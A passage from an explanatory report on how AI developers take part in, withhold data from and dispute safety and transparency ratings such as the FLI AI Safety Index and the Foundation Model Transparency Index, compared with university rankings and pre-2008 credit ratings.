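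The second is that buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose 25 of every 100 firms have never measured their quality and would average a score of 50. Of the other 75, the 25 with scores below about 33 stay silent, and they average about 17. Buyers can't distinguish the two groups, so they guess 33 for every silent firm, which benefits the weaker ones.

Firms must also be unable to lie, but universities had already sent false figures to US News. And buyers must notice when a firm withholds information.

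### Testing the theory on law schools

The best schools were the first to stop cooperating, although under the simple version of the theory they should have been the last. Outside the top 14, almost 75% of the schools that had answered the survey in 2022 did so again in 2023, according to a US News statement in TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News, Department of Education and Law Schools Take the Gloves Off* (2023).

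Reputation explains much of this. Suppose buyers already know that a firm's score is between 90 and 100. Even suspicious buyers won't guess below 90 if it stays silent. If publishing has a drawback equivalent to losing five points, every firm in that group will stay silent, because buyers will guess 95 and even a firm with a perfect score would do no better by publishing. In the original example, where buyers knew nothing, the same drawback would keep only firms below 10 silent. For a law school, the drawback might be the pressure to choose students by their test scores.

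Schools with weaker reputations had more to lose. George Mason had climbed from the lowest tier to 30th, and TaxProf Blog (2022) reprinted a commentary asking how such schools could show their progress without a ranking. George Mason's dean, Ken Randall, pointed out that most students don't attend a top-ten school (ABA Journal, *More top law schools boycott US News rankings*).

The later figures fit this explanation fairly well. The number of schools sending no data fell from 62 in the 2023 edition to 41 in the 2025 edition, but all 13 of the leading schools that had withdrawn still sent none. Of those 41 schools, 14 ranked 18th or higher and another 14 ranked 166th or lower. The lowest-ranked schools may have had little to gain by cooperating, since US News would probably have ranked them near the bottom anyway.

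Still, this is an imperfect test, because the schools that withdrew hid very little. Applicants could read the schools' ABA figures, and US News listed these schools alongside the others, so many applicants may not have noticed that a school had withdrawn.

### Medical schools

Harvard Medical School left the rankings in January 2023. Its dean, George Daley, wrote in *HMS Withdraws From U.S. News & World Report Rankings* that he had considered leaving since he became dean six years earlier and that the law schools' example had compelled him to act. The medical schools at Columbia, Stanford, Penn and Mount Sinai also announced that they would leave. Mount Sinai's deans, Charney and Muller (2023), described the response from students and staff as overwhelmingly positive.

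US News gave numerical ranks to medical schools that did not participate in 2023, but stopped in 2024. By then, 20% of the previous year's top 100 had not returned its survey. It replaced the ranks with four broad tiers, apparently because it lacked the data for anything finer, and listed schools that sent no data as "unranked", according to a Chronicle of Higher Education article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News Replaces Ordinal Ranking Of Medical Schools With Tiers* (2024). About 27% of law schools also sent no data that year, but US News still ranked them.

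It was much easier to notice that the medical schools had withheld data, but applicants had little reason to think badly of Harvard or Johns Hopkins for being unranked. US News arguably lost more than the schools did, because its list now left out some of the country's best-known medical schools. It still used four tiers in April 2026, when only 102 of the 203 schools it had surveyed qualified for its research list, according to Advisory Board's *The best medical schools for 2026, according to US News* (2026). The rest had either declined to take part or supplied too little data.

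## What happens when an AI developer does not take part?

When a developer ignores a rater, the rater usually grades it anyway using public evidence, and the grade often suffers little. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) once gave its top grade to a company that had not answered its survey. Not responding matters more when a rater needs facts that only the company has, such as what data it used for training. Developers can also withhold cooperation less visibly, by publishing a safety report late, refusing to sign a code of practice or closing researchers' accounts.

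### Who answers the Future of Life Institute's survey

FLI has sent companies a survey for each of the four editions of its index. The table shows each company's grade and score, and whether it answered. Z.ai appeared under its old name, Zhipu AI, in the first two editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13), links only | C+ (2.64), no | C+ (2.67), yes | C+ (2.66), yes |
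| OpenAI | D+ (1.32), no | C (2.10), yes | C+ (2.31), yes | C (2.28), yes |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55), links only | C- (1.76), no | C (2.08), yes | C (2.01), yes |
| Meta | F (0.65), links only | D (1.06), no | D (1.10), no | D+ (1.32), yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.11), yes | F (0.62), yes | D (1.12), yes | D- (0.88), yes |
| xAI | D- (0.75), yes | D (1.23), yes | D (1.17), yes | F (0.65), no |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37), no | D (1.02), no | F (0.47), no |
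| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98), no | D- (0.87), no |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33), no |
| *Average, answered* | 0.93 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| *Average, did not answer* | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the 85-question survey for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent only links to information they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute cut the next survey to 34 questions and focused it on subjects companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of models inside the company.

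Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey in late 2025. Meta followed in 2026, after FLI had advised it to complete the survey. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had received the same advice but didn't answer. xAI, which had answered all three earlier surveys, stopped. FLI noted the change but gave no reason.

Refusing is often temporary, since all four companies that gave no real answers in 2024 were answering by 2026. The shorter survey may have helped. The publicity may have helped too, because FLI names the companies that don't respond.

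### Does silence lower a grade?

In 2026, the companies that answered scored more than three times as high on average as those that didn't. But in the first two editions, the companies that didn't answer scored higher on average. The order reversed mainly because Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had good grades, began to answer.

Anthropic's result in July 2025 is the best evidence that a company can decline to answer a survey without hurting its rating. According to a grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic did not respond. It still ranked first overall and got an A- for both governance and information sharing, the domains where survey answers should matter most. When it answered the next survey, its overall score rose by 0.03.

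Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 when it began to answer FLI's survey, and FLI praised it for sharing details of its whistleblowing policy. But its grade for information sharing fell from B to C. In the same edition, DeepSeek's grade in that domain rose from F to C-, although it did not answer the survey. FLI had added several indicators, so neither grade change shows much about the effect of answering.

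xAI provides a test in the other direction. Its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 when it stopped answering, and Axios reported its drop from fourth place to seventh. It lost most in governance, where it went from D to F, and in information sharing, where it went from C to D. This is what we would expect if silence had hurt it. However, DeepSeek's overall score fell slightly more, although it had never answered a survey, and Z.ai also fell from D to F in governance despite answering. Silence may explain part of xAI's decline, but something else was clearly pulling down grades at the bottom of the table.

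Meta was the only company whose score rose in 2026. It had also published a more detailed safety framework, so the survey can't explain the whole increase. Perhaps the fairest comparison is between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies with no published safety framework. Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and scored 0.87.

Under FLI's rules, the direct penalty for not taking part is small. In 2024, FLI lowered a company's grade in one domain by one step if the company did not engage with the survey. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total score, so the penalty was about 0.05 points. The closest two companies were 0.10 points apart, so the penalty could not have changed the ranking.

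Since then, survey engagement has been one of the indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators used in 2026 equally, dropping from an A to an F on this one would lower the overall score by 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points. Reviewers choose their own weights, but even a much heavier weight would explain only a small part of xAI's fall.

Answering can also harm a company. In 2024, FLI asked whether companies had an internal audit team to check how they managed risk. xAI's respondent wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". xAI also said that it didn't have a safety team yet but was starting interviews. It got a C for transparency, the joint highest grade in that domain, and an F for governance. Zhipu AI replied to several questions that the information was "not convenient to disclose".

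OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A reader would have struggled to learn this from public documents. A company with a weak policy can therefore have good reason to leave the survey blank, especially since the penalty for doing so is small.

A favourable survey answer may help a company more than it should. FLI's 2026 evidence describes Anthropic's safety framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey answers. FLI can't check such claims, so a company that doesn't answer gives up a chance to improve the evidence about itself.

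### Falling participation in the Transparency Index

Participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which asks companies to report on themselves, has gone the other way.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies contacted | 19 | 23 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 14 | 7 |
| Companies scored on a report the researchers wrote | 0 | 6 |
| Companies not scored | 5 | 10 |

The share of companies that agreed to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the website of Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index. The share fell partly because CRFM contacted different companies in 2025, including more Chinese ones. All nine companies scored in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025.

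But those nine don't include companies that left the index altogether. Wan and colleagues report that Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined in 2025, and that Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied. Microsoft and Stability AI had taken part the year before.

The researchers reported three companies' explanations without naming the companies. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses. A third said its team was too busy, which is more believable because companies had four weeks, or six with an extension, to collect information from several departments and decide what they were willing to publish.

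None of the companies that left received a score. The researchers scored six others without their help because they considered them too important to omit. They chose Anthropic and xAI for their advanced models, Alibaba and DeepSeek as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for its image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. Microsoft and Nvidia are also major companies, but they avoided a rating by declining to take part.

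Among the companies that the researchers scored, not writing a report seems to lower a company's score more than ignoring FLI's survey does. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. One reason for the gap is that researchers can't find information that hasn't been published.

The companies that wrote reports were also more open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators for things that are inherently public, such as releasing a model's weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Every company earned two of these points, for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to its model, so the averages on the other four indicators were 2.6 and 1.5. This suggests that the companies without reports would have scored well below the others even if they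 had written them, though probably not 29 points below.

The missing information is mostly about how companies build their models. On 59% of the indicators about training data, computing power and other resources, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. The same was true of about 20% of the indicators on the model itself and on its use after release.

Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't write reports but did respond when the researchers sent them draft scores. Corrections and new disclosures at this stage raised companies' scores by almost ten points on average. Anthropic finished with 46 points, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta, all of which had written reports. A company can therefore leave most of the work to the researchers and still correct what they missed.

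Rating a company that does not take part is also getting easier. For the six reports they wrote themselves, the researchers searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for eight. A person still had to check its results. The agent helped little with training data and computing power, where it added information for at most one indicator per company, presumably because there was so little to find.

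### Late and missing model reports

A company can answer every survey and still fail to publish the documents raters rely on. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later, explaining that it still considered the model experimental. This might have been reasonable for a small trial, but ordinary users already had access, and during those weeks they couldn't read the results of Google's safety tests.

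A rater that collects evidence once or twice a year can easily miss a delay like this. FLI collected evidence until 24 June 2025, and the model card was available by then. The Transparency Index is stricter. A company earns a point for evaluating risks only if it publishes the results when it releases the model. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only four of the 13 companies to pass in 2025.

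Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, but it did publish a model card. There it reported that training used 7.38 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and it estimated the resulting greenhouse gas emissions at 1,999 tonnes. IBM was the only other large American technology company in the index to disclose anything about environmental impact.

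Meta's Transparency Index score fell by 29 points in 2025 even though the company wrote its own report, while Anthropic's fell by five points without one. Cooperation with a rater is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has become more or less open.

### Declining a voluntary code

Companies also choose whether to sign codes of practice. The most important is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

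Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, arguing that other parts would damage innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position.

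Meta's objection may be sincere, though companies with similar products and legal teams reached the opposite conclusion. The refusal doesn't appear to have hurt Meta's rating much. FLI raised the company's grade for information sharing from D- to D+ in 2026, while the refusal still stood.

Signing isn't strong evidence of good practice either. Mistral signed the entire code and came last in FLI's index. In the Transparency Index, companies that had signed at least part of the code scored an average of 11 points higher than those that hadn't, but without IBM's score of 95, the difference shrinks to about four points.

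A company can also sign a code and then not follow it. All six companies in FLI's first edition had signed the commitments made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included publishing a safety framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one by December 2024. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. Z.ai and Mistral, which also signed, still had not done so in mid-2026. Failing to keep a commitment is less conspicuous than Meta's open refusal, and arguably worse, because Meta said publicly what it would not do.

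### Restricting outside researchers

Much of the public evidence about AI models comes from people who test them through ordinary accounts. Developers can limit this testing through their terms of use, or by closing accounts when prompts look like misuse. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as a criminal, so a company can have an innocent reason for blocking both.

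Midjourney closed the account of Reid Southen, a film artist who was testing how closely its image generator would reproduce scenes from films. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney closed those as well. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the case in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. The tests concerned copyright, but a company could close a safety researcher's account in the same way.

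Researchers have asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or take legal action against people who test models in good faith. The Transparency Index gives a point to companies that disclose their policy on such legal action. It groups this with six other indicators on monitoring models after release, including ones on rewards for finding flaws and a procedure for reporting them. Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven in 2025. Researchers therefore have no public assurance that these companies won't punish them, though the scores don't show that the companies do.

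Some companies help outsiders study their models. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models. Z.ai lets outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, according to FLI's December 2025 edition. Z.ai had a D overall at the time, so a company with a low grade can still cooperate with evaluators.

Such restrictions could damage ratings more than an unanswered survey. If a company doesn't answer FLI's survey, the reviewers still have benchmark results and other researchers' findings. If it also keeps researchers away from its models, some of that evidence will never exist, and the company may look better as a result.

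### Who would notice?

When law schools stopped sending data to US News, it could keep ranking them because their accreditor made them publish most of the figures the magazine needed. FLI is in a fairly similar position because it can use public evidence without asking permission, but no accreditor makes every AI developer publish the same figures in the same format. Laws in California and the EU now require some documents, but much of the disclosure about training and internal use remains voluntary.

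The Transparency Index is closer to the medical school rankings, which depended more on schools' own data. But when the researchers can't find a piece of information about a company, the index gives the company no point for it rather than listing the company as "unranked". Companies that the index chooses to score therefore get low scores if they stay silent.

Few readers are likely to notice who took part. FLI's scorecard has a row showing which companies answered its survey, but readers who see a letter grade quoted elsewhere don't get that information. Fortune (2025) mentioned that five of eight companies had responded to the survey for the December 2025 edition, but its story was mainly about the companies' poor grades on existential safety. Microsoft's absence from the Transparency Index is even harder to notice, because readers would have to think to look for the company.

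Business customers can respond better than most readers, since they can ask a developer for the missing information before signing a contract. Someone choosing a chatbot at home can't, and probably judges the company by its reputation. In mid-2025, Anthropic's position resembled Yale's because it was already at the top, it published a lot, and nobody had much reason to think it was hiding something.

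Since December 2025, the highest-graded companies have all answered FLI's survey, and every company that hasn't has received a D or lower. This is closer to what disclosure theory predicts, and if it lasts, readers will have better grounds for distrusting a company that stays silent. They should still be careful about judging the Chinese companies this way. FLI acknowledged in July 2025 that its index rewards self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. DeepSeek may have something to hide, or it may see little point in answering an American nonprofit's questions.

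## How do AI developers dispute ratings, and when are they right?

AI developers dispute ratings by sending the rater corrections, dismissing a grade in the press or questioning the rater's motives. OpenAI has also subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute (FLI), though in a lawsuit that was not about FLI's grades. Developers have good grounds for some complaints. FLI campaigns on AI policy, for example, and gives companies credit for endorsing a statement it promoted. But correcting for the complaints we can quantify would change most companies' scores only slightly.

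### Correcting facts

The mildest kind of dispute is a correction before publication. In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index sent companies their scores and let them submit rebuttals. In 2025, scores rose by an average of almost ten points at this stage, but companies could also gain points by publishing something new during the review, so the increase doesn't show how often the initial scores were wrong.

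Factual disputes, such as whether a company had published a document by the deadline, are usually the easiest to settle. OpenAI's complaint about how Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's parental alerts is another dispute of this kind. A company that is hostile to a rater may still be right about the facts, just as some of the law schools that boycotted US News were right about errors in their data.

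### Dismissing the grade in the press

Mistral, which came last in FLI's July 2026 edition, told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that businesses that download its models can adapt them as they choose and add whatever safety controls they need. It also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

Mistral has a point about at least one indicator. FLI gives credit for protections that stop people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). A developer can enforce these protections on its own servers but has little control over a model that people have downloaded.

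This explains very little of Mistral's grade, though. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators for current harms equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add 4 ÷ 54, or about 0.07 points, raising Mistral's grade from 0.33 to 0.40. Mistral would still be last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. Openness may also hurt Mistral on other indicators, such as watermarking, but DeepSeek also releases its models openly and would gain from the same adjustments.

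A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Mistral got an F in both domains that cover these. Mistral argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. That is a serious policy argument, but it isn't evidence of how carefully Mistral tests its own models.

### Questioning the critic's motives

In autumn 2025, OpenAI publicly questioned who was funding its critics, including Encode, a youth-led group with three full-time employees that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the brief and Encode's incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions", according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025).

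Encode denies that Musk funds it. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, who also sits on FLI's grading panel, called suggestions of a hidden agenda "false and a distraction", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Encode sided with Musk in his lawsuit to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, but that is weak evidence that he funds it, because many people who work on AI safety opposed the plan.

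Kwon also described The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, as newly formed after Musk sued. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it was 19 months old, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. That would mean it started around March 2024, shortly after Musk's first lawsuit. Kwon's chronology was defensible, but it is almost no evidence of who funded the group, which had brought in less than $75,000 in the previous year.

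The question is more reasonable for FLI, because Musk gave it $10 million for research in 2015. However, FLI's index shows no sign of favouring him. In July 2026, OpenAI came second and Musk's company, xAI, got an F.

Knowing who funds a rater helps readers decide how closely to check its work, but it can't show that a particular grade is wrong. A company that has found an error can simply point to it.

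### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025) reports that OpenAI had countersued Musk for alleged harassment, and that a judge ruled in August 2025 that he had to face those claims. This gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to look for evidence that Musk was behind campaigns against it.

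Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, The Midas Project and FLI, said OpenAI had subpoenaed them. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, received a subpoena in August, and FLI received its own on 2 October.

Kwon published the requests to Encode, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed in *OpenAI #15*, a post that is strongly critical of OpenAI. Several of the nine requests asked about Musk's involvement with Encode or his donations to it. Others asked for:

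- the names of all Encode's funders, with the date and amount of every contribution
- its communications with FLI or Meta about OpenAI or the lawsuit
- all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure
- all its documents about California's SB 53, which was still a bill and which Encode was helping to promote.

The Midas Project received similar demands about its funders and OpenAI's restructuring. It had published a 50-page report on OpenAI, partly based on confidential conversations with former employees, so complying would have exposed some of its sources.

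The published requests don't mention FLI's index, and OpenAI answered FLI's survey for both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. The case therefore shows how a rater can come under legal pressure, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was retaliating for a grade.

Kwon called the subpoenas a routine way to find out whether competitors were working with OpenAI's critics. He said requests for "all" documents are standard opening language, which lawyers negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, considered those suggestions an attempt to weaken the bill. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice.

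Kwon's explanation is plausible up to a point, since lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's lobbying documents to learn whether Musk was funding the group. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit. It had filed an amicus brief, which gives a court an outsider's view, and the brief included information about Encode's funding. Page added that The Midas Project and two other groups OpenAI subpoenaed had not filed briefs.

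James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant. In August, the court had also expressed concern about how much information OpenAI was seeking. A magistrate judge then stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from investigating Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). This ruling doesn't settle whether the demands on nonprofits were lawful.

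Calvin believes OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested instead that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. But Kwon defended the requests rather than blaming the lawyers. Some OpenAI staff were uncomfortable too, and Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The way the subpoenas were delivered added to the alarm. A sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Kwon said the person hired to deliver the papers had phoned ahead. Johnston was away when someone came to his door, and he received the subpoenas by email.

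OpenAI seems to have learned little from Encode, which refused to hand over documents and, according to Calvin, heard nothing more. Kwon later wrote that discovery, the stage when each side can demand evidence, had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. California had already passed SB 53, and OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. DW reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 after a jury found he had sued too late. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

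The subpoenas still burdened the groups that received them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached refused to cover The Midas Project, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. A small rater could face similar problems even if it won every legal argument.

### Is the Future of Life Institute impartial?

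FLI is an advocate as well as a rater. Tegmark has called for "an FDA for AI", modelled on the US agency that approves medicines (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). In October 2025, FLI recruited public figures to sign a statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

One of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The Future of Life Institute counts this as voluntary cooperation, but a company could be completely open about its risks and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The objection to this indicator is sound because the indicator rewards agreement with the institute's policy as if it were transparency.

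Its effect is probably small. With equal weights, getting an A instead of an F on one of these ten indicators changes a company's score by about 0.07 points, and if every company gets the same mark, their order doesn't change. But 0.07 points is more than three times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+, so a small bias could change a letter grade.

The indicator for answering FLI's own survey is easier to defend, because FLI publishes the answers in full, which adds to the public evidence. But answering is weak evidence of good safety practice. Tegmark told Axios that the rising response rate "shows that they care", yet Z.ai has answered all four surveys and has a D-.

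FLI's views could have a larger effect through the existential safety domain, where every company scored badly. If we recalculate the overall scores from the published letter grades without that domain, the top four companies each gain about 0.2 points and stay in the same order. FLI's concern with existential risk therefore makes its grades harsher, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic ranks above Meta.

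Companies can also object to the choice of reviewers. Besides Revanur, the panel of seven includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also averages their grades, which limits the influence of any one reviewer.

Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one marks OpenAI two full letters too low. Averaged over four reviewers and six domains, that error would lower OpenAI's overall score by about 0.08 points (2 ÷ 4 ÷ 6). OpenAI could lose its C+ but not its second place, because Google DeepMind was 0.27 points behind. Averaging does much less to correct a leaning that most of the panel shares. FLI admits that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement, although it would be hard to find AI safety experts with no opinion about the risks.

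OpenAI would have a reasonable complaint if Revanur graded it, because Encode had campaigned against its restructuring and supported its opponent in court. OpenAI's subpoena of Encode would be a poor reason to exclude her. If FLI removed every reviewer whose organisation a company had subpoenaed, companies could use subpoenas to choose their graders. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't see whether or how Revanur graded OpenAI.

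FLI can't verify companies' claims, but it tries to compensate. It prioritizes companies' own documents, marks survey answers clearly in the evidence and uses investigative journalism to find practices that companies haven't disclosed. In 2026, it began asking about financial and governance ties between companies and their outside evaluators. These steps don't replace an audit. But unverified claims are more likely to make a company look too good than too bad, so readers have more reason than companies to complain about the lack of verification.

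Companies that keep good practices private have a legitimate complaint, since FLI may mistake their secrecy for poor safety. They can correct this by publishing more, except where that would create a security risk.

### How much a letter grade can hide

OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but the company kept its C because the score didn't cross a grade boundary.

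Three very small changes in reviewers' judgement could have produced OpenAI's lower grade. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a grade by one step, such as from B to B-, the overall score falls by 0.3 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or 0.0125 points. FLI had also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and a new reviewer, Robert Trager, had joined the panel. OpenAI could fairly object to anyone who cited the lower grade as evidence that its practices had worsened.

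The same argument wouldn't work for xAI, whose score fell by 0.52, because a fall that large would take more than 40 of these one-step changes.

### When raters disagree

A company can also object that another rater gave it a better score. Meta and Google DeepMind are a good example.

| Rating | What it covers | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | Text of the safety framework | 21% | 20% |
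| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | 5% | 20% |
| FLI safety frameworks, 2026 | Safety framework | C- | C |
| FLI overall, 2026 | Six domains | D+ | C |

AI Lab Watch, a project Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, rates Meta very differently than SaferAI does, but the two ratings don't contradict each other. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch covers many practices besides safety frameworks. A company with a fairly detailed framework and weak practices elsewhere could deserve both scores. Meta could cite SaferAI's score as evidence about its framework, but not about its safety as a whole.

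FLI's and SaferAI's ratings are harder to reconcile because the two use similar indicators to assess frameworks. Some of the difference may come from timing, since Meta and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks before FLI's 2026 edition. The rest could come from the reviewers' judgement.

Research on ESG ratings provides a way to analyse such disagreements. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. They traced 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights.

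Raters differ in measurement when they use different evidence to judge the same thing. One might assess whistleblower protection by reading a company's policy, and another by looking at how the company has treated its critics. Raters differ in scope when only one of them considers an issue, such as military work, and in weights when they disagree about how much an issue should count.

Differences in scope and weights are often legitimate, because a school and a bank need to know different things about a chatbot. Differences in measurement are a bigger problem, because two raters that claim to assess the same practice should reach similar answers. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced its scores in individual categories. This could be true of FLI's reviewers too, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic led in five of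 six domains because its practices were better or because reviewers had a good overall impression of the company.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear in both FLI's December 2025 edition and the Transparency Index scores given earlier. The correlation between their two sets of scores is about 0.8. This is higher than the average correlation between ESG ratings, but five companies are far too few for a reliable comparison. Both raters also reward disclosure, so they could agree about how open a company is and both be wrong about how safe it is.

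### Telling a sound objection from obstruction

Every company with a bad grade has a motive to complain, so the motive tells us little about whether the complaint is right. These questions are more useful:

- Can someone outside the company check the objection? A claim that a tester used the wrong account settings names a fault that a retest can find. A general accusation of bias doesn't, unless the company identifies a grade and the evidence that contradicts it.
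- Would accepting the objection change the result? A correction worth 0.07 points could have given OpenAI a C+, but it would have left Mistral with an F.
- Has the company offered the missing evidence? If it says a rater has ignored its safety work, it can publish that work or, if the details are dangerous, show them to an outside assessor in confidence.
- Does the company apply the same standard to ratings it likes? Its complaint about a panel is less convincing if it advertised a better grade from that panel the year before.
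- Is the company asking only for what it needs to settle the question? OpenAI could have asked The Midas Project whether Musk funded it, and Johnston said that he would gladly have answered.

A company can have a legitimate question and still pursue it obstructively. OpenAI was entitled to look for evidence about Musk, but its demand for every document on SB 53 went far beyond that. Raters should correct mistakes even when the company that reports them has behaved badly, because otherwise readers are left with a wrong grade.

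## Why did credit ratings paid for by issuers fail before 2008?

Credit rating agencies, unlike nonprofit raters such as the Future of Life Institute, earn most of their money from the organisations whose debt they rate. Before 2008 they gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that they soon downgraded to junk. Being paid by issuers gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, but it was only one of several causes. Banks could choose among agencies, regulation made a high grade valuable whether or not it was accurate, and the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

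### What the letters mean and why investors needed them

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A rating agency estimates how likely the borrower (the issuer) is to default and publishes its estimate as a letter grade. The three dominant agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. On S&P's scale, the best grade is AAA. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and the rest are "junk". Each step on the scale, such as from A to A-, is called a notch.

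The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

By then, regulators had written ratings into law. In 1936, American regulators banned banks from holding bonds below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. Later rules also tied ratings to capital, the money a bank must have to absorb losses. From 2001, an American bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities backed by similar loans. A bank could therefore want securities with a AAA rating even if it doubted the analysis behind the rating.

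### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank buys $100 million of mortgages and sells investors the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The AAA tranche, worth $80 million, gets paid first. The other $20 million absorbs losses before the AAA investors lose anything. If foreclosure recovers half the value of each defaulted loan, 40% of the loans have to default before losses reach the AAA tranche.

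If the pool has 1,000 equal loans and each has an independent 10% chance of defaulting, about 100 will default, and almost never more than 130, so the AAA tranche looks extremely safe. But if a nationwide fall in house prices raises every borrower's chance of default to 45%, about 450 loans will default. The pool will lose $22.5 million, and the AAA investors will bear $2.5 million of that. The rating therefore depends on how likely borrowers are to default together.

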